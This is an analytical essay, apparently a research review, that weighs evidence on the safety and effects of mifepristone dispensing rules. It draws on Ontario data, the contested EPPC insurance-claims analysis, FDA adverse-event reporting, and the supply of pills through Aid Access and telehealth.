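Canada loosened its rules on mifepristone further than the United States or Britain did. When the drug became available there in January 2017, under conditions similar to the American ones, prescribers needed training, patients signed a consent form, and prescribers handed over the drug and watched the patient take it. Regulators removed these conditions over the following months. From November 7, 2017, any authorized prescriber could prescribe mifepristone and any pharmacist could dispense it, as with an ordinary medicine.

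Ontario is attractive to researchers because one public insurer covers almost everyone in the province. Its records include visits to any hospital there, whether or not the patient contacts the abortion provider again, so researchers lose track of very few patients.

In *Trends in Abortion Rates in Ontario, Canada*, Schummers, Dunn and colleagues used these records for an interrupted time series, which compares what happened after a policy change with a projection of the earlier trend. They projected the abortion rate from the years 2012 to 2016 and compared this projection with the actual rate after November 2017. They left the first nine months of 2017 out of their models because conditions were changing quickly.

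Those are the months when the restrictions applied. The study therefore compares a period when mifepristone was unavailable with a period when it was available without special restrictions. This measures the combined effect of the drug and the light regulation, so it can't show what the restrictions themselves did. A closer look at 2017 wouldn't help much, because only 8 percent of Ontario's abortions that year, up to early November, used medication.

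The same group's earlier analysis of safety ran to March 2020 and has the same limitation. It defined a severe adverse event as a transfusion, abdominal surgery, intensive care or sepsis in a patient with a recorded abortion complication. These events followed 53 of 195,183 abortions before mifepristone and 29 of 84,032 once it was available without restrictions, or about 0.03 percent in both periods. The rate of ectopic pregnancies found after an abortion rose from 0.15 to 0.22 percent, but the later rate was no higher than the earlier upward trend predicted. The stable rate of severe events suggests that a health system can add an unrestricted abortion pill without an overall increase in severe complications. But 98 percent of Ontario's abortions were surgical before mifepristone, so the analysis doesn't compare pills under tight rules with pills under loose ones.

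For readers who regard abortion as the harm, the abortion rate matters most. Ontario's rate fell from 15.6 per 1,000 females aged 15 to 44 in 2012 to 13.8 in 2016, then more slowly to 12.3 in 2021, before rising to 14.1 in 2022. Schummers and colleagues estimate that by late 2022, the availability of mifepristone as an ordinary prescription was associated with 1.9 more abortions per 1,000 than expected from the earlier trend, with an interval from 0.7 to 5.4. That is roughly 5,500 more abortions a year in Ontario.

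It is unknown how much of this increase came from removing the restrictions and how much from having the drug at all. Some of it may be due to neither, because the calculation assumes that the decline from 2012 to 2016 would have continued for another six years. Abortion rates also rose after 2020 in Scotland, Switzerland and the United States, and researchers have suggested causes including the cost of living and falling use of effective contraception. Still, the estimate is a reason not to assume that easier access leaves the number of abortions unchanged.

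### Randomized evidence

None of these studies randomly assigned patients to groups, which is the best way to avoid comparing groups that differed from the start. A recent trial in JAMA Internal Medicine did, but it tested a different part of the REMS, the Patient Agreement Form, which patients still have to sign. When FDA reviewers tried to drop the form in 2016, they called it "duplicative" of other counseling, according to *FDA preemption of conflicting state drug regulation*.

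Syfrah (2026), a website that republishes trial registrations, describes the design. The trial enrolled 637 people at five clinics between January and October 2025. All first received standard counseling and the FDA's medication guide. Half then took a 12-question test before seeing the form, and the other half took it after reading and signing the form. The questions covered the form's contents, such as how to take the pills and when to seek medical care.

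The two groups knew the same amount, according to *Mifepristone study highlights need for more transparency, data collection*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The form therefore appears to add nothing that patients who have just had counseling can recall the same day. The trial didn't measure health outcomes, or whether patients remembered the advice a week later while bleeding at home. It also didn't directly test the in-person rule, since everyone took part at a clinic. But it is relevant to one of the FDA's old arguments for the rule, that handing over the drug gave staff a chance to counsel patients. The trial suggests that repeating information may do little for patients who have already received it, and the same could be true of an extra conversation at the handover.

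Researchers can also randomly assign patients to a telephone or face-to-face consultation, as planned for a Scottish trial in *UTAH* (Reynolds-Wright, Norrie and Cameron, 2021). The trial's main measure is whether the abortion works, which a trial of moderate size can assess. Rare complications are much harder to assess. A trial would need about 7,800 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of serious events from 0.3 to 0.6 percent.

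### Using the reversals of 2020 and 2021

American courts and regulators suspended the rule, reinstated it and suspended it again within nine months, which came close to an experiment. If the rule prevented complications, they should have risen, fallen and risen again as it changed. The pandemic would be unlikely to produce the same pattern by coincidence.

*Safety and Efficacy of Telehealth Medication Abortions in the US* (Upadhyay, Koenig and Meckstroth, 2021) reports on patients of Choix, an online clinic in California that opened while the injunction was in force. Choix treated 141 patients between October 2020 and January 2021. Staff reached 128 of them at least once and learned of no serious events. With a group that small, the true rate of serious events could be as high as 2.3 percent. The study doesn't compare these patients, treated while the rule was suspended, with patients treated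 after it returned.

A before-and-after comparison would need far more people than that, and would have to account for the many patients who still collected mifepristone in person while the rule was not in force. If only a tenth of patients switched to mail and their risk doubled, the overall complication rate would rise by just a tenth. Researchers would do better to compare clinics that began mailing pills in July 2020 with clinics that did not, and to follow both groups through the rule's reversals. The FDA may also add evidence, since it had reportedly begun a new study of mifepristone by June 2026 (Mogensen, 2026, *FDA just launched a study on the abortion pill*, Scientific American).

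State laws offer another comparison. When Upadhyay and colleagues published the CHAT results, 11 states allowed abortion but prohibited no-test telehealth abortion. In states that already had such laws in April 2021, the end of federal enforcement would have changed much less for patients, who lived through the same pandemic as patients elsewhere. Complications in those states could show what would have happened in other states if the federal rule had stayed. The comparison would work best for 2021 and 2022, before retail pharmacies could seek certification. According to Drug Topics (2026), pharmacies now fill about 61 percent of mifepristone prescriptions in the 11 states where abortion is legal but telehealth is restricted, so many patients there no longer get the drug from a clinic.

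## Checking the disputed adverse-event counts

The highest estimates of harm from mifepristone come from insurance claims, the bills that clinics, hospitals and pharmacies send to insurers. In April 2025 the Ethics and Public Policy Center (EPPC), a conservative think tank that opposes abortion, published *The Abortion Pill Harms Women* (Hall and Anderson, 2025), an analysis of 865,727 insured mifepristone abortions from 2017 to 2023. The paper found what it calls a serious adverse event within 45 days of 10.93 percent of these abortions. It compares this with the drug's label, which puts serious reactions at less than 0.5 percent, and concludes that the true rate is at least 22 times as high.

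Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. called the analysis "alarming" at a Senate hearing that May. In September he and Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, cited it in a letter promising a review of the drug, according to the FactCheck.org article *Trump Officials Cite Dubious Estimates of Medication Abortion Harms* (2025).

The 10.93 percent figure includes everyone in the database, however they received the pills, so it cannot be used to measure the effect of the in-person rule. In early 2026 EPPC added a comparison of the periods before and after a court first suspended the rule. That comparison uses the same definition of a serious event, which is what most of the dispute is about.

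### What EPPC counted

Hall and Anderson bought access to a commercial database of claims on private insurers, Medicaid and other public programs. They identified an abortion from a billing code for medication abortion, a mifepristone prescription, or a diagnosis of elective termination or unwanted pregnancy plus other billing codes that fit a mifepristone abortion. They then searched claims from the next 45 days for codes that suggested a complication. Physicians on their team graded these codes on a five-point severity scale and kept the severe and life-threatening ones.

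In *Digging into the Math of a Study Attacking the Safety of the Abortion Pill*, a 2025 Washington Post analysis, Kessler compared EPPC's categories with the figures on the drug label.

| Category | EPPC | Drug label |
|---|---|---|
| Other abortion-specific complications | 5.68% | Not listed |
| Emergency room visit | 4.73% | Up to 4.6% |
| Hemorrhage | 3.31% | 0.1% |
| Follow-up surgical procedure | 2.84% | 2.6% to 3.8% |
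| Infection | 1.34% | 0.2% |
| Hospitalization | 0.66% | Up to 0.7% |
| Ectopic pregnancy | 0.35% | Not listed |
| Other life-threatening events | 0.22% | Not listed |
| Transfusion | 0.15% | Up to 0.5% |
| Sepsis | 0.10% | 0.2% |
| **Overall rate of serious events** | **10.93%** | **Below 0.5%** |

EPPC's rates for emergency visits, follow-up procedures and hospitalizations are close to the label's, and its rates for transfusion and sepsis are lower. EPPC reasonably treats the match on emergency visits as a sign that its data are sound. But up to 4.6 percent of patients in the label's trials made emergency visits, while the label's summary figure for serious adverse events is less than 0.5 percent, so the trial researchers cannot have counted most of those visits as serious. Much of the 22-fold gap therefore comes from EPPC's broader definition of a serious event.

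### Which criticisms stand

Some of the criticism is wrong. Creinin and Turok (2025), in *False serious adverse events claims with medication abortion*, written for the Society of Family Planning, say that the Ethics and Public Policy Center (EPPC) added up events, so that a patient who had a transfusion in the hospital would count twice. But the ten categories add up to about 19 percent, while the overall rate is 10.93 percent. These numbers fit EPPC's explanation in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Largest Study on Chemical Abortion* (2025) that it counted each abortion once, however many events followed. Creinin and Turok also say that EPPC mixed in reports from the FDA's adverse-event database, but Hall and Anderson describe using those reports only to choose which billing codes to look for.

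The most detailed critique is *Review of Hall and Anderson Report on Abortion Safety* (Upadhyay, 2025). Upadhyay, who led the CHAT study of telehealth patients, objects that 24,563 of the 94,605 abortions the report counted as having a serious adverse event involved a follow-up procedure to complete the abortion. About 3 to 5 percent of patients need more medication or a procedure, and researchers normally record this as treatment failure. EPPC's spokesman told Kessler that a procedure counted only when it met the FDA's criteria for a serious event, and that it would not have been necessary if the drug had worked. A failed treatment matters to the patient, but Upadhyay's objection holds. If a routine procedure to empty the uterus is a serious adverse event, then every surgical abortion is one too, and by that measure the pills prevent far more serious events than they cause.

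Subtracting the 24,563 patients in this category from EPPC's total wouldn't correct it, because some of them also had other events. Removing the category would lower the overall rate by at most 2.84 percentage points, to about 8.1 percent.

Emergency visits are harder to judge. Under FDA guidance, a visit without hospital admission is serious only if it meets another criterion, such as a threat to life. Many patients go to an emergency room to ask whether their bleeding is normal or whether they are still pregnant. The Ethics and Public Policy Center (EPPC) replies in *Excluded Adverse Events in Real-World Study of Mifepristone* (2025) that it left out 72 percent of visits, 98,483 in all, because they were minor or unrelated to the abortion. That answers the charge that it counted every visit. Whether the remaining visits were serious depends on the codes EPPC used, and it has not published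 the full list.

The hemorrhage figure looks badly inflated. Medication abortion always causes bleeding, and Creinin and Turok point out that hospitals code vaginal bleeding as hemorrhage whether it is light or heavy. EPPC says it excluded normal bleeding, but it reports hemorrhage after 3.31 percent of abortions and transfusion after only 0.15 percent, so at most about one in 22 of the patients it counted as hemorrhaging received blood.

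EPPC's largest category, "other abortion-specific complications," covers 49,169 abortions, or 5.68 percent of the total. EPPC says the codes in this category come overwhelmingly from two of the groups that Medicare uses to pay for hospital stays, one of which covers abortions completed with a surgical procedure. But only 0.66 percent of all the abortions led to a hospitalization that EPPC counted, so most of the patients in this category must have been outpatients. For an outpatient, such a code may mean little more than another failed abortion. Upadhyay also objects that the category includes suicidal and homicidal thoughts, but EPPC's spokesman told Kessler that no patient had either code within the 45 days, so removing them would not change the count.

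EPPC has the better argument on ectopic pregnancy, at least for judging the in-person rule. Creinin and Turok would exclude these cases because the drug doesn't cause them. EPPC agrees that it doesn't, but counts 3,062 ectopic pregnancies as failures to detect the condition before prescribing. Detection is one of the few things a clinic visit could plausibly improve. However, EPPC acknowledges that the data show only that a patient received the drug, not that she took it. A clinician who is still investigating a possible ectopic pregnancy may give a patient the pills and tell her to wait for the results before taking them.

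EPPC may also have counted some miscarriages as abortions, since doctors use mifepristone and misoprostol for both. It says it required a diagnosis of elective termination or unwanted pregnancy when a patient had a prescription for mifepristone alone, but it describes no such check for patients prescribed both drugs.

EPPC will not name its database. It cites a confidentiality agreement meant to protect the vendor from political backlash, and says others can repeat the analysis with similar data. But outside researchers cannot repeat it exactly without the full list of codes, and they cannot check what kinds of patients the database covers. The Restoration of America Foundation published a similar report three days before EPPC's. The two reports share some identical numbers, so they do not independently confirm each other.

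Baser, Guo and Yapar come closest to a replication in *Does the Abortion Pill Harm Women*, a 2025 conference abstract. They used a named database, from Kythera Labs, with 301,972 commercially insured patients and 78,140 on Medicaid. They kept EPPC's 45-day window but counted only six kinds of event, leaving out follow-up procedures and the vague "other" category. They found adverse-event rates of 7 percent for commercially insured patients and 5 percent for those on Medicaid. They describe their results as about 75 percent lower than EPPC's, but the commercial rate is only 36 percent lower and the Medicaid rate 54 percent lower.

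Their result suggests that EPPC's high rate isn't unique to its unnamed database. Analysts will find rates of several percent if they count diagnoses and emergency visits, and far lower rates if they count treatments such as transfusion and major surgery. For example, a 2015 study of Medicaid claims, which FactCheck.org cites, put serious events at 0.23 percent for abortions of all kinds.

A serious-event rate of around 1 percent is a much more defensible reading of EPPC's data than 11 percent. Creinin and Turok accept that four of EPPC's categories meet the FDA's definition of a serious event: hospitalization, transfusion, sepsis and other life-threatening events. These affected between 0.66 percent of abortions, if every such patient was hospitalized, and 1.13 percent, if no patient had more than one kind of event. That range is somewhat above the label's summary figure, but insured patients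 may be less healthy than average because many plans cover abortion only when the pregnancy endangers the patient's health.

### What the before-and-after comparison implies

*Data Reveals the FDA's Removal of In-Person Dispensing Requirement Increased the Dangers*, a fact sheet Hall and Anderson published in March (2026), splits the database at July 13, 2020, the date of the Maryland injunction. The rate of serious events was 10.15 percent before that date and 11.50 percent after it, and the rate of ectopic pregnancy rose from 0.27 to 0.41 percent. The later period includes the 90 days in early 2021 when the rule was back in force, which Hall and Anderson rightly say would make any effect look slightly smaller.

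The reported 1.35-point rise in serious events is certainly statistically significant, given the hundreds of thousands of abortions in each period. Chance can't explain the rise, but many things besides the rule changed in 2020.

Most patients in the later period still received the drug in person. To estimate the rate among the others, Hall and Anderson assumed that the in-person rate stayed at 10.15 percent and that remote patients accounted for the whole rise. The later rate is then an average of the two groups:

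**Later rate = (remote share × remote rate) + (in-person share × in-person rate)**

Solving for the remote rate gives:

**Remote rate = in-person rate + (rise ÷ remote share)**

If 10 percent of later prescriptions were remote, the remote rate must have been 10.15 + 1.35/0.10 = 23.65 percent for serious events and 0.27 + 0.14/0.10 = 1.67 percent for ectopic pregnancy. Hall and Anderson say they have no firm data on the remote share and work through examples of 10 and 25 percent. The table adds two smaller shares.

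| Remote share of later prescriptions | Implied remote rate of serious events | Implied remote rate of ectopic pregnancy |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15.55% | 0.83% |
| 10% | 23.65% | 1.67% |
| 5% | 37.15% | 3.07% |
| 2% | 77.65% | 7.27% |

The smaller the share of remote patients, the more dangerous remote dispensing would have to be to explain the rise. If that share were below 1.5 percent, remote dispensing could not explain the full rise even if every remote patient had a serious event.

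Telehealth abortions probably made up a small share of this database. Hall and Anderson based their 10 percent on national figures, which include people who paid for the pills themselves. Their database leaves out cash payments, which they acknowledge are "disproportionately common for abortion." Upadhyay told FactCheck.org that the online clinics of those first years did not accept insurance, so the database would contain "very, very few if any telehealth abortions." In a May 2026 brief to the Supreme Court, 360 reproductive health researchers also argued that insurance did not cover the "vast majority" of telehealth prescriptions in this period, according to *Republicans Repeat Problematic Estimate of Medication Abortion Harms* (2026), also by FactCheck.org. Some ordinary clinics may have mailed pills and billed insurers, so the share was presumably above zero, but 10 percent looks too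 high and 25 percent much too high.

The implied rates can also be compared with those observed in telehealth patients, most cleanly for ectopic pregnancy, where the count depends less on how one defines a serious event. At the implied rate of 1.67 percent, the CHAT study should have found about 74 ectopic pregnancies among its 4,454 abortions with a known outcome, but it found six. In Britain after the rules changed, about 0.2 percent of patients had an ectopic pregnancy, including those whose clinicians found it before treatment. The rate in pregnancies generally is 2 percent, so a rate of 1.67 percent among telehealth patients would imply that remote screening caught almost no ectopic pregnancies.

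Comparing CHAT's rate of serious events, 0.34 percent of abortions with a known outcome, directly with EPPC's would be unfair to EPPC, because CHAT counted far fewer kinds of events as serious. But follow-up surgery, a large component of EPPC's measure, did not increase in Britain when most patients switched to telehealth.

EPPC's own figures also undermine the assumption that the in-person rate held steady. Before July 2020, while the in-person rule was in force, the rate of serious events varied between 9.6 and 11.0 percent across successive four-quarter periods. That range is slightly wider than the 1.35-point rise. If the in-person rate had been 11.0 percent in the later period instead of 10.15 percent, the implied remote rate, assuming a 10 percent remote share, would drop from 23.65 to 16 percent. If the in-person rate had been 11.5 percent, the implied remote rate would be the same.

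The timing fits poorly too. Hall and Anderson say remote dispensing grew from nothing to about 30 percent of mifepristone abortions over three years. If it grew steadily, its share would have averaged about 5 percent in the first year and 25 percent in the last. With adverse-event rates of 10.15 percent for in-person dispensing and 23.65 percent for remote dispensing, the overall rate should have been about 10.8 percent in the first year and 13.5 percent in the last. But EPPC's four-quarter rates after July 2020 stayed between 11.2 and 12.2 percent, higher than expected in the first year and lower than expected in the last.

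Other changes could have raised the rate without any contribution from mailed pills:

- The pandemic disrupted doctors' offices, so patients may have gone to emergency rooms for routine follow-up.
- After *Dobbs*, many patients traveled farther for an abortion, and patients who live far from their provider visit emergency rooms more often.
- Doctors increasingly used mifepristone for miscarriage, which has slightly higher complication rates than abortion. Any miscarriages that EPPC counted by mistake would have pushed up the later rate.
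- Hospitals may have changed how they code complications, or the mix of insurers and patients in the database may have shifted.

Hall and Anderson did not adjust for any of these. The rise in ectopic pregnancies deserves more attention than the rise in serious events, because the British study also recorded more ectopic pregnancies discovered after treatment. Chance could explain the British increase. Earlier treatment might explain part of the rise in both countries.

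EPPC could test its explanation more directly by comparing telehealth patients with clinic patients in the same months, since insurance claims usually record whether a consultation took place by telehealth. It could also publish separate figures for early 2021, when the rule briefly returned, to show whether complications among telehealth providers' patients fell and then rose again.

### The gap in the reporting record

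The FDA's count of complications depends on people reporting them, and since 2016 the agency has required prescribers to report only deaths. When it later reviewed the in-person rule, it relied partly on how few reports it had received.

In May 2026, the Fifth Circuit, quoting one of its earlier rulings, called it "unreasonable for an agency to eliminate a reporting requirement" and then use the resulting lack of data to support its decision (Duncan, 2026, *State of Louisiana versus Food & Drug Administration*). Danco, the manufacturer, answered that federal law still requires drug companies to report adverse events they know about. The court replied that Danco has no direct relationship with patients and little ability to track what happens to them. Greer Donley, a law professor at the University of Pittsburgh, told FactCheck.org that the 2016 change removed extra requirements and left mifepristone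 with the standard reporting for approved drugs. The court and Donley are both correct, since mifepristone is still under normal oversight, which misses many complications.

The court's objection is strongest against any claim that few reports mean few complications. It is weaker against the FDA's comparison of months with and without the in-person rule in 2020 and 2021, because the reporting requirements were the same throughout. Underreporting would bias that comparison only if clinicians who mailed pills heard about fewer complications than those who dispensed them in person. That is possible, but the bigger problem is that the FDA had only eight reports to compare. It would have had more if prescribers had still been required to report serious events.

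The FDA periodically publishes its totals, most recently in *Mifepristone U.S. Post-Marketing Adverse Events Summary through 12/31/2024*. *Abortion Pill Kills*, a web page by the anti-abortion group Live Action, quotes 4,252 reported cases since 2000, including 1,056 hospitalizations, 606 transfusions and 422 infections, 79 of them severe. The same patient may be counted in several of these categories. In the edition covering reports through 2022, the FDA warned that it could not attribute the events to mifepristone with certainty, because the reports often lack information about the patient's health and treatment.

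The FDA's totals probably miss most transfusions. About 7.5 million people had used the drug by the end of 2024, so the 606 reported transfusions work out to 0.8 per 10,000 users. The British study recorded 2.3 per 10,000 after its rules changed, and EPPC's claims data show 15. If those rates apply to American users overall, the FDA has received reports of roughly a twentieth to a third of the transfusions. Live Action adds that some providers advise patients to tell emergency staff they are having a miscarriage, which would hide complications from both the FDA and insurance databases.

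The count of deaths should be more complete, because prescribers still have to report any death they learn of. The FDA received reports of 36 deaths through 2024, or 0.48 per 100,000 users. ANSIRH (2025) considers 14 of them apparently unrelated to the abortion, including seven involving drugs or overdose, three confirmed or suspected homicides and two suicides. Excluding those 14 would leave 22 deaths, or about 0.3 per 100,000. Some of the exclusions are debatable. For example, one of the 14 died of blood clots in the lungs, and pregnancy itself raises the risk of clots. Even with all 36 deaths included, the rate is below the 0.7 per 100,000 that ANSIRH gives for abortion overall. These totals cannot show whether mailing changed the risk of death, because the in-person rule was in force for most of the 24 years they cover.

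### The FDA's current study

The FDA is now running a safety study that should avoid some of these problems. Officials said in June that it would take about six months and that the agency had sped up its preparations after talks with anti-abortion groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *FDA launches mifepristone study after pressure from Trump’s right flank* (2026). The FDA disclosed the design in October in its *Federal Defendants’ Status Report* (2026), filed in the Louisiana case.

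The study uses Sentinel, a network of databases held by insurers and health systems that the FDA can query without collecting the records in one place. Researchers will compare about 100,000 women who used mifepristone in the first ten weeks of pregnancy with about 100,000 in a comparison group, adjusting for differences between the groups. Surgical abortion is the only comparison named in the filing. They will also run TreeScan, a data-mining method that searches many diagnoses for unexpected problems. The FDA says it has already validated its methods for identifying abortions, complications and factors that could distort the result. This addresses one of the main weaknesses of EPPC's analysis, if the agency publishes its definitions.

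With groups this large, the study could reliably detect a fairly small difference, such as serious events in 0.37 percent of one group and 0.30 percent of the other. But comparing pills with surgery can't show whether dispensing the pills in person is safer than mailing them. The status report doesn't mention a comparison of those two methods, though it says the FDA has other ways of evaluating the drug's safety and is gathering data outside Sentinel. If the study relies mainly on insurance records, it will also miss many telehealth patients, for the same reason that EPPC's does. If 5 percent of the mifepristone group used telehealth, the study could reliably detect an increase in their risk only if it nearly doubled, from 0.30 to about 0.55 percent.

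The FDA expects results by mid-December 2026 and a written report no later than March 2027. ABC News' *FDA says its safety review of abortion pill will continue* (2026) reports that Americans United for Life, which opposes abortion, condemned the timetable as a failure of leadership. The agency is also reviewing petitions that together cite more than 170 publications. Some of the petitions ask it to restore the in-person rule. The rulings from Hawaii and Virginia require the agency to compare mifepristone with certain drugs of similar risk and, if it considers imposing restrictions, to take into account the views of patients, providers and pharmacists. The FDA will decide whether to change the restrictions only after finishing both the study and this wider review.

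## Following people who were delayed, turned away or went elsewhere

Studies of clinic patients leave out people who could not afford the visit, gave up, or ordered pills from abroad. For the years the in-person rule was in force, the best evidence about them comes from Aid Access, a nonprofit that the Dutch physician Rebecca Gomperts founded in 2018 to mail abortion pills to people in the United States.

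### Ordering pills online while the rule was in force

Aid Access worked outside the American medical system. A person filled in an online form, a doctor checked it for medical problems and to make sure the pregnancy was no more than ten weeks along, and a partner organization mailed mifepristone and misoprostol. In March 2019 the FDA warned the service that it was distributing an unapproved drug, but Aid Access continued.

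It received 57,506 requests between March 2018 and March 2020, about 79 a day, as Aiken, Starling and Gomperts (2021), in *Factors Associated With Use of an Online Telemedicine Service*, report. Half of the people asking had children, and a fifth were under 20. They could give several reasons for not using a clinic:

| Reason | Share of requests |
|---|---|
| Could not afford a clinic abortion | 73.5% |
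| Feared a partner or relative would find out | 49.3% |
| Nearest clinic too far away | 40.4% |
| Could not take time off work or school | 37.6% |
| More comfortable at home | 28.2% |

Requests also rose with distance in the county figures, by 41 percent for every additional 47 miles to the nearest clinic. The increase was smaller in poor counties, where many people could not have afforded a nearby clinic either.

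The in-person rule can explain only part of the 57,506 requests to Aid Access, because price and state law also gave people reasons to look outside the legal channel. A medication abortion at a clinic cost between $250 and $2,000, according to *The economic context of pursuing online medication abortion in the United States*, while Aid Access asked for a donation of about $90 and accepted less. State laws added waiting periods and extra appointments. At least 19 states also banned telehealth abortion, so lifting the federal rule would have changed little there. Residents of those states made the most requests relative to population. In California, where the federal rule was the main legal obstacle to mailing pills, the request rate was less than a quarter of Louisiana's, the highest in the country.

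The numbers were also small compared with the number of legal abortions. Aid Access received about 29,000 requests a year, or about 3 percent of the 930,160 abortions that American clinicians provided in 2020, a total cited in *Medication abortion via digital health in the United States* (Kumsa, Prasad and Shaban-Nejad, 2023). That percentage overstates Aid Access's share, because many people who asked never received pills. It also understates informal supply as a whole, because others bought pills in Mexico, from friends or from websites that asked no medical questions.

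### How self-managed abortions turned out

Aid Access mailed pills to 4,584 people in its first year. In *Safety and effectiveness of self-managed medication abortion provided using online telemedicine*, Aiken, Romanova and colleagues (2022) analyzed what these people later told the service. Of the 3,186 who replied (about 70 percent), 389 had not taken the pills, most often because they had miscarried first, gone to a clinic instead or decided to continue the pregnancy.

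Among the 2,797 people who took the pills, 96.4 percent ended the pregnancy without a procedure. Twenty-nine people, or 1.0 percent (interval 0.7 to 1.5 percent), had a serious adverse event, which here means a blood transfusion, intravenous antibiotics or death. Nobody reported a death to the service, but it might well not have heard of one among the 1,398 people who never replied.

That rate is about three times the 0.34 percent in CHAT, the study of legal telehealth patients. Some of the gap probably comes from how researchers collected the reports. Aid Access relied on users' own accounts, and about 0.7 percent of CHAT patients reported a serious event when asked in paid surveys. The definitions also differ, since CHAT counted overnight hospital stays as serious events but not antibiotic treatment alone.

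Delay explains another part. When they asked for help, 95 percent of users were no more than seven weeks pregnant, but the pills took one to three weeks to arrive, so 14 percent took them at ten weeks or later. In that late group, 2.3 percent had a serious event, compared with 0.8 percent of the rest. If everyone had faced the lower rate, there would have been about 23 serious events instead of 29. Legal services can be slow too. Kumsa and colleagues note that in one American project that ran before the pandemic, telehealth patients waited 11 days for mifepristone and clinic patients waited 6.

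The number of ectopic pregnancies looks too low. At the 0.2 percent rate seen in Britain, about six of the people who replied would have had one. No one who took the pills reported one, and about two people had symptoms of one and got treatment without taking the pills. The gap may be chance, or people with bad outcomes may have been less likely to reply. Three of the study's four authors, including Gomperts, had worked or interned at Aid Access.

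Many people who try to end a pregnancy alone never get these drugs. *Self-Managed Abortion Attempts Before vs After Changes in Federal Abortion Protections* (Ralph, Schroeder and colleagues, 2024) reports two surveys of about 7,000 women and girls each, one in the winter of 2021–22 and the other in mid-2023. Of the 236 in the later survey who had ever tried, only about a quarter had used mifepristone or misoprostol. Similar numbers had used herbs or hit themselves in the stomach. A third said the attempt worked, a fifth went on to have an abortion at a clinic, and 14 percent continued the pregnancy. About 15 percent had a complication that needed treatment by a doctor or nurse.

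The risk of bypassing a clinic depends greatly on where people go instead. But it would be wrong to attribute that 15 percent to the in-person rule. Most of the attempts were before 2020, many when the respondent was a teenager, and only 6 percent of respondents said a clinic was too far or hard to reach.

Ralph and colleagues also found that the share of women who had ever tried rose from 2.4 to 3.4 percent between the surveys, and they suggest that people are relying more on such methods. I would not put much weight on the size of that increase.

 

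The number of respondents who said their latest attempt was in the 2010s rose from 55 to 82 between the surveys. A court ruling in 2022 cannot have caused that increase, so either the samples differed or women had become more willing to answer.

### The legal channel after the rule went

The Society of Family Planning, a research group that supports legal abortion, runs #WeCount, the main monthly count of abortions by American clinicians. Its figures begin in April 2022, a year after the FDA stopped enforcing the in-person rule. Telehealth accounted for 5 percent of abortions then, 27 percent in the first half of 2025 (Society of Family Planning, 2025) and 29 percent by December 2025 (Society of Family Planning, *#WeCount Report April 2022 through December 2025*, 2026). Clinicians provided 1.13 million abortions in 2025, more than 300,000 of them by telehealth.

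The 5 percent figure is the most direct evidence about the rule because it predates *Dobbs*. It probably understates the long-run effect, since online clinics needed time to open and patients needed time to hear of them. The 29 percent figure overstates the effect because clinicians working under shield laws provided just over half of December 2025's telehealth abortions (14,870) to patients in states that ban abortion or restrict telehealth. Telehealth in the remaining states made up about 13 percent of all abortions nationally.

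These counts are partly estimates. For 2025, #WeCount had to estimate 22 percent of abortions, twice the earlier share, because some providers did not report. It also counts pills sent, whether or not they are taken. #WeCount has tracked telehealth abortions since April 2022 and added shield-law abortions in July 2023, when clinicians began providing them. Live Action relays a complaint that wrongly dates the start of telehealth tracking to late 2023.

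Walk-in pharmacies have taken up little of the new business. The USC Schaeffer Institute's *Despite FDA Rule Change, Few Retail Pharmacies Dispense Mifepristone* summarizes a JAMA study by University of Southern California researchers that compared the two years before and after January 2023, when the FDA let retail pharmacies seek certification. After the change, pharmacies filled about 2,700 mifepristone prescriptions a month. Where telehealth abortion is legal, walk-in pharmacies served fewer than 2 percent of the patients who used a pharmacy, and mail-order pharmacies served the rest. In the 11 states where abortion is legal but telehealth is restricted, walk-in pharmacies filled about 61 percent of the prescriptions.

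Both percentages are shares of what pharmacies dispense, so they leave out pills that clinics hand to patients. The 61 percent therefore doesn't show that most patients in those states have stopped getting the drug at a clinic.

The mailed supply must also have been larger than 2,700 a month. *Online Medication Abortion Direct-to-Patient Fulfillment* (Brander, Nouhavandi and Thompson, 2024) examined the records of a single online pharmacy that mailed about 200 prescriptions a day in March 2023, or more than 6,000 a month. It was already mailing 88 a day in March 2022. The USC researchers saw dispensing rise sharply right after January 2023, but some of that rise may reflect which sales their data captured.

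### Why the national count rose

The monthly average in #WeCount rose from 77,560 abortions in 2022 to 93,900 in 2025, so telehealth did more than replace clinic visits. Some of the added patients would earlier have ordered pills informally, which #WeCount did not count, and others would have continued the pregnancy. Lifting the in-person rule could have caused both changes. But state bans, not the rule change, closed clinics and sent their patients looking for pills or a clinic elsewhere, and the national total cannot be used to separate this shift from the other two.

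People moved from informal to legal supply while still using Aid Access. By 2022 the service was working within the formal health system in 20 states, and Aiken (2022) left those states out when counting its informal requests. An Aid Access abortion in one of those states would now enter the official count, even if the patient got the same drugs from the same service as before.

In the other 30 states, informal demand did not shrink. Requests averaged 82.6 a day between September 2021 and the leak of the *Dobbs* draft in May 2022, according to the review *Public health and clinical implications of Dobbs v. Jackson*. That is slightly more than the whole country had sent before the pandemic, although the FDA had stopped enforcing its rule months earlier. Texas accounts for some of this demand. When the state banned most abortions after six weeks in September 2021, requests from Texans jumped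 from about 11 to 138 a day, then settled near 30, according to *Association of Texas Senate Bill 8 With Requests for Self-managed Medication Abortion* (Aiken, Starling and colleagues, 2022).

People who would have gone without an abortion are the hardest to count, and the Society of Family Planning says #WeCount cannot estimate unmet need. Kumsa and colleagues describe a modeling study that used the link between travel distance and abortion rates in 2018 and 2019 to estimate that telehealth could raise the rate from 11.1 to 12.3 per 1,000 women of reproductive age. If so, about one in ten people who would have had an abortion if telehealth were available went without one. The estimate assumes that distance itself lowers the abortion rate and that telehealth would remove that effect.

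*Dobbs* then had a far larger effect. Requests to Aid Access from the 30 states rose to 213.7 a day after the ruling. *Provision of Medications for Self-Managed Abortion* (2024), by Aiken, Wells, Gomperts and Scott, also covered online sellers and community networks, which are mostly volunteers who pass on pills. The monthly number of sets of pills sent out by all informal suppliers rose from 1,407 before the ruling to 5,931 in the six months after it, according to Healio's *Self-managed abortion medication distribution outside formal settings rose after Dobbs* (2024). Community networks supplied about half.

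The researchers estimated the number of self-managed abortions by multiplying each source's supply of pills by the share of recipients who use them. The UT Austin College of Liberal Arts gives these shares as 88 percent for services like Aid Access, 97 percent for community networks and an assumed 86 percent for online sellers. The resulting estimate was about 26,000 additional self-managed abortions in six months, a figure News From The States also reports. Clinicians provided about 32,000 fewer abortions over the same period, so the increase in self-managed abortions was about four-fifths the size of that drop. The two groups may not be the same people, but the comparison suggests that much of the demand persists even under a ban, which is a far harsher restriction than having to collect a pill in person.

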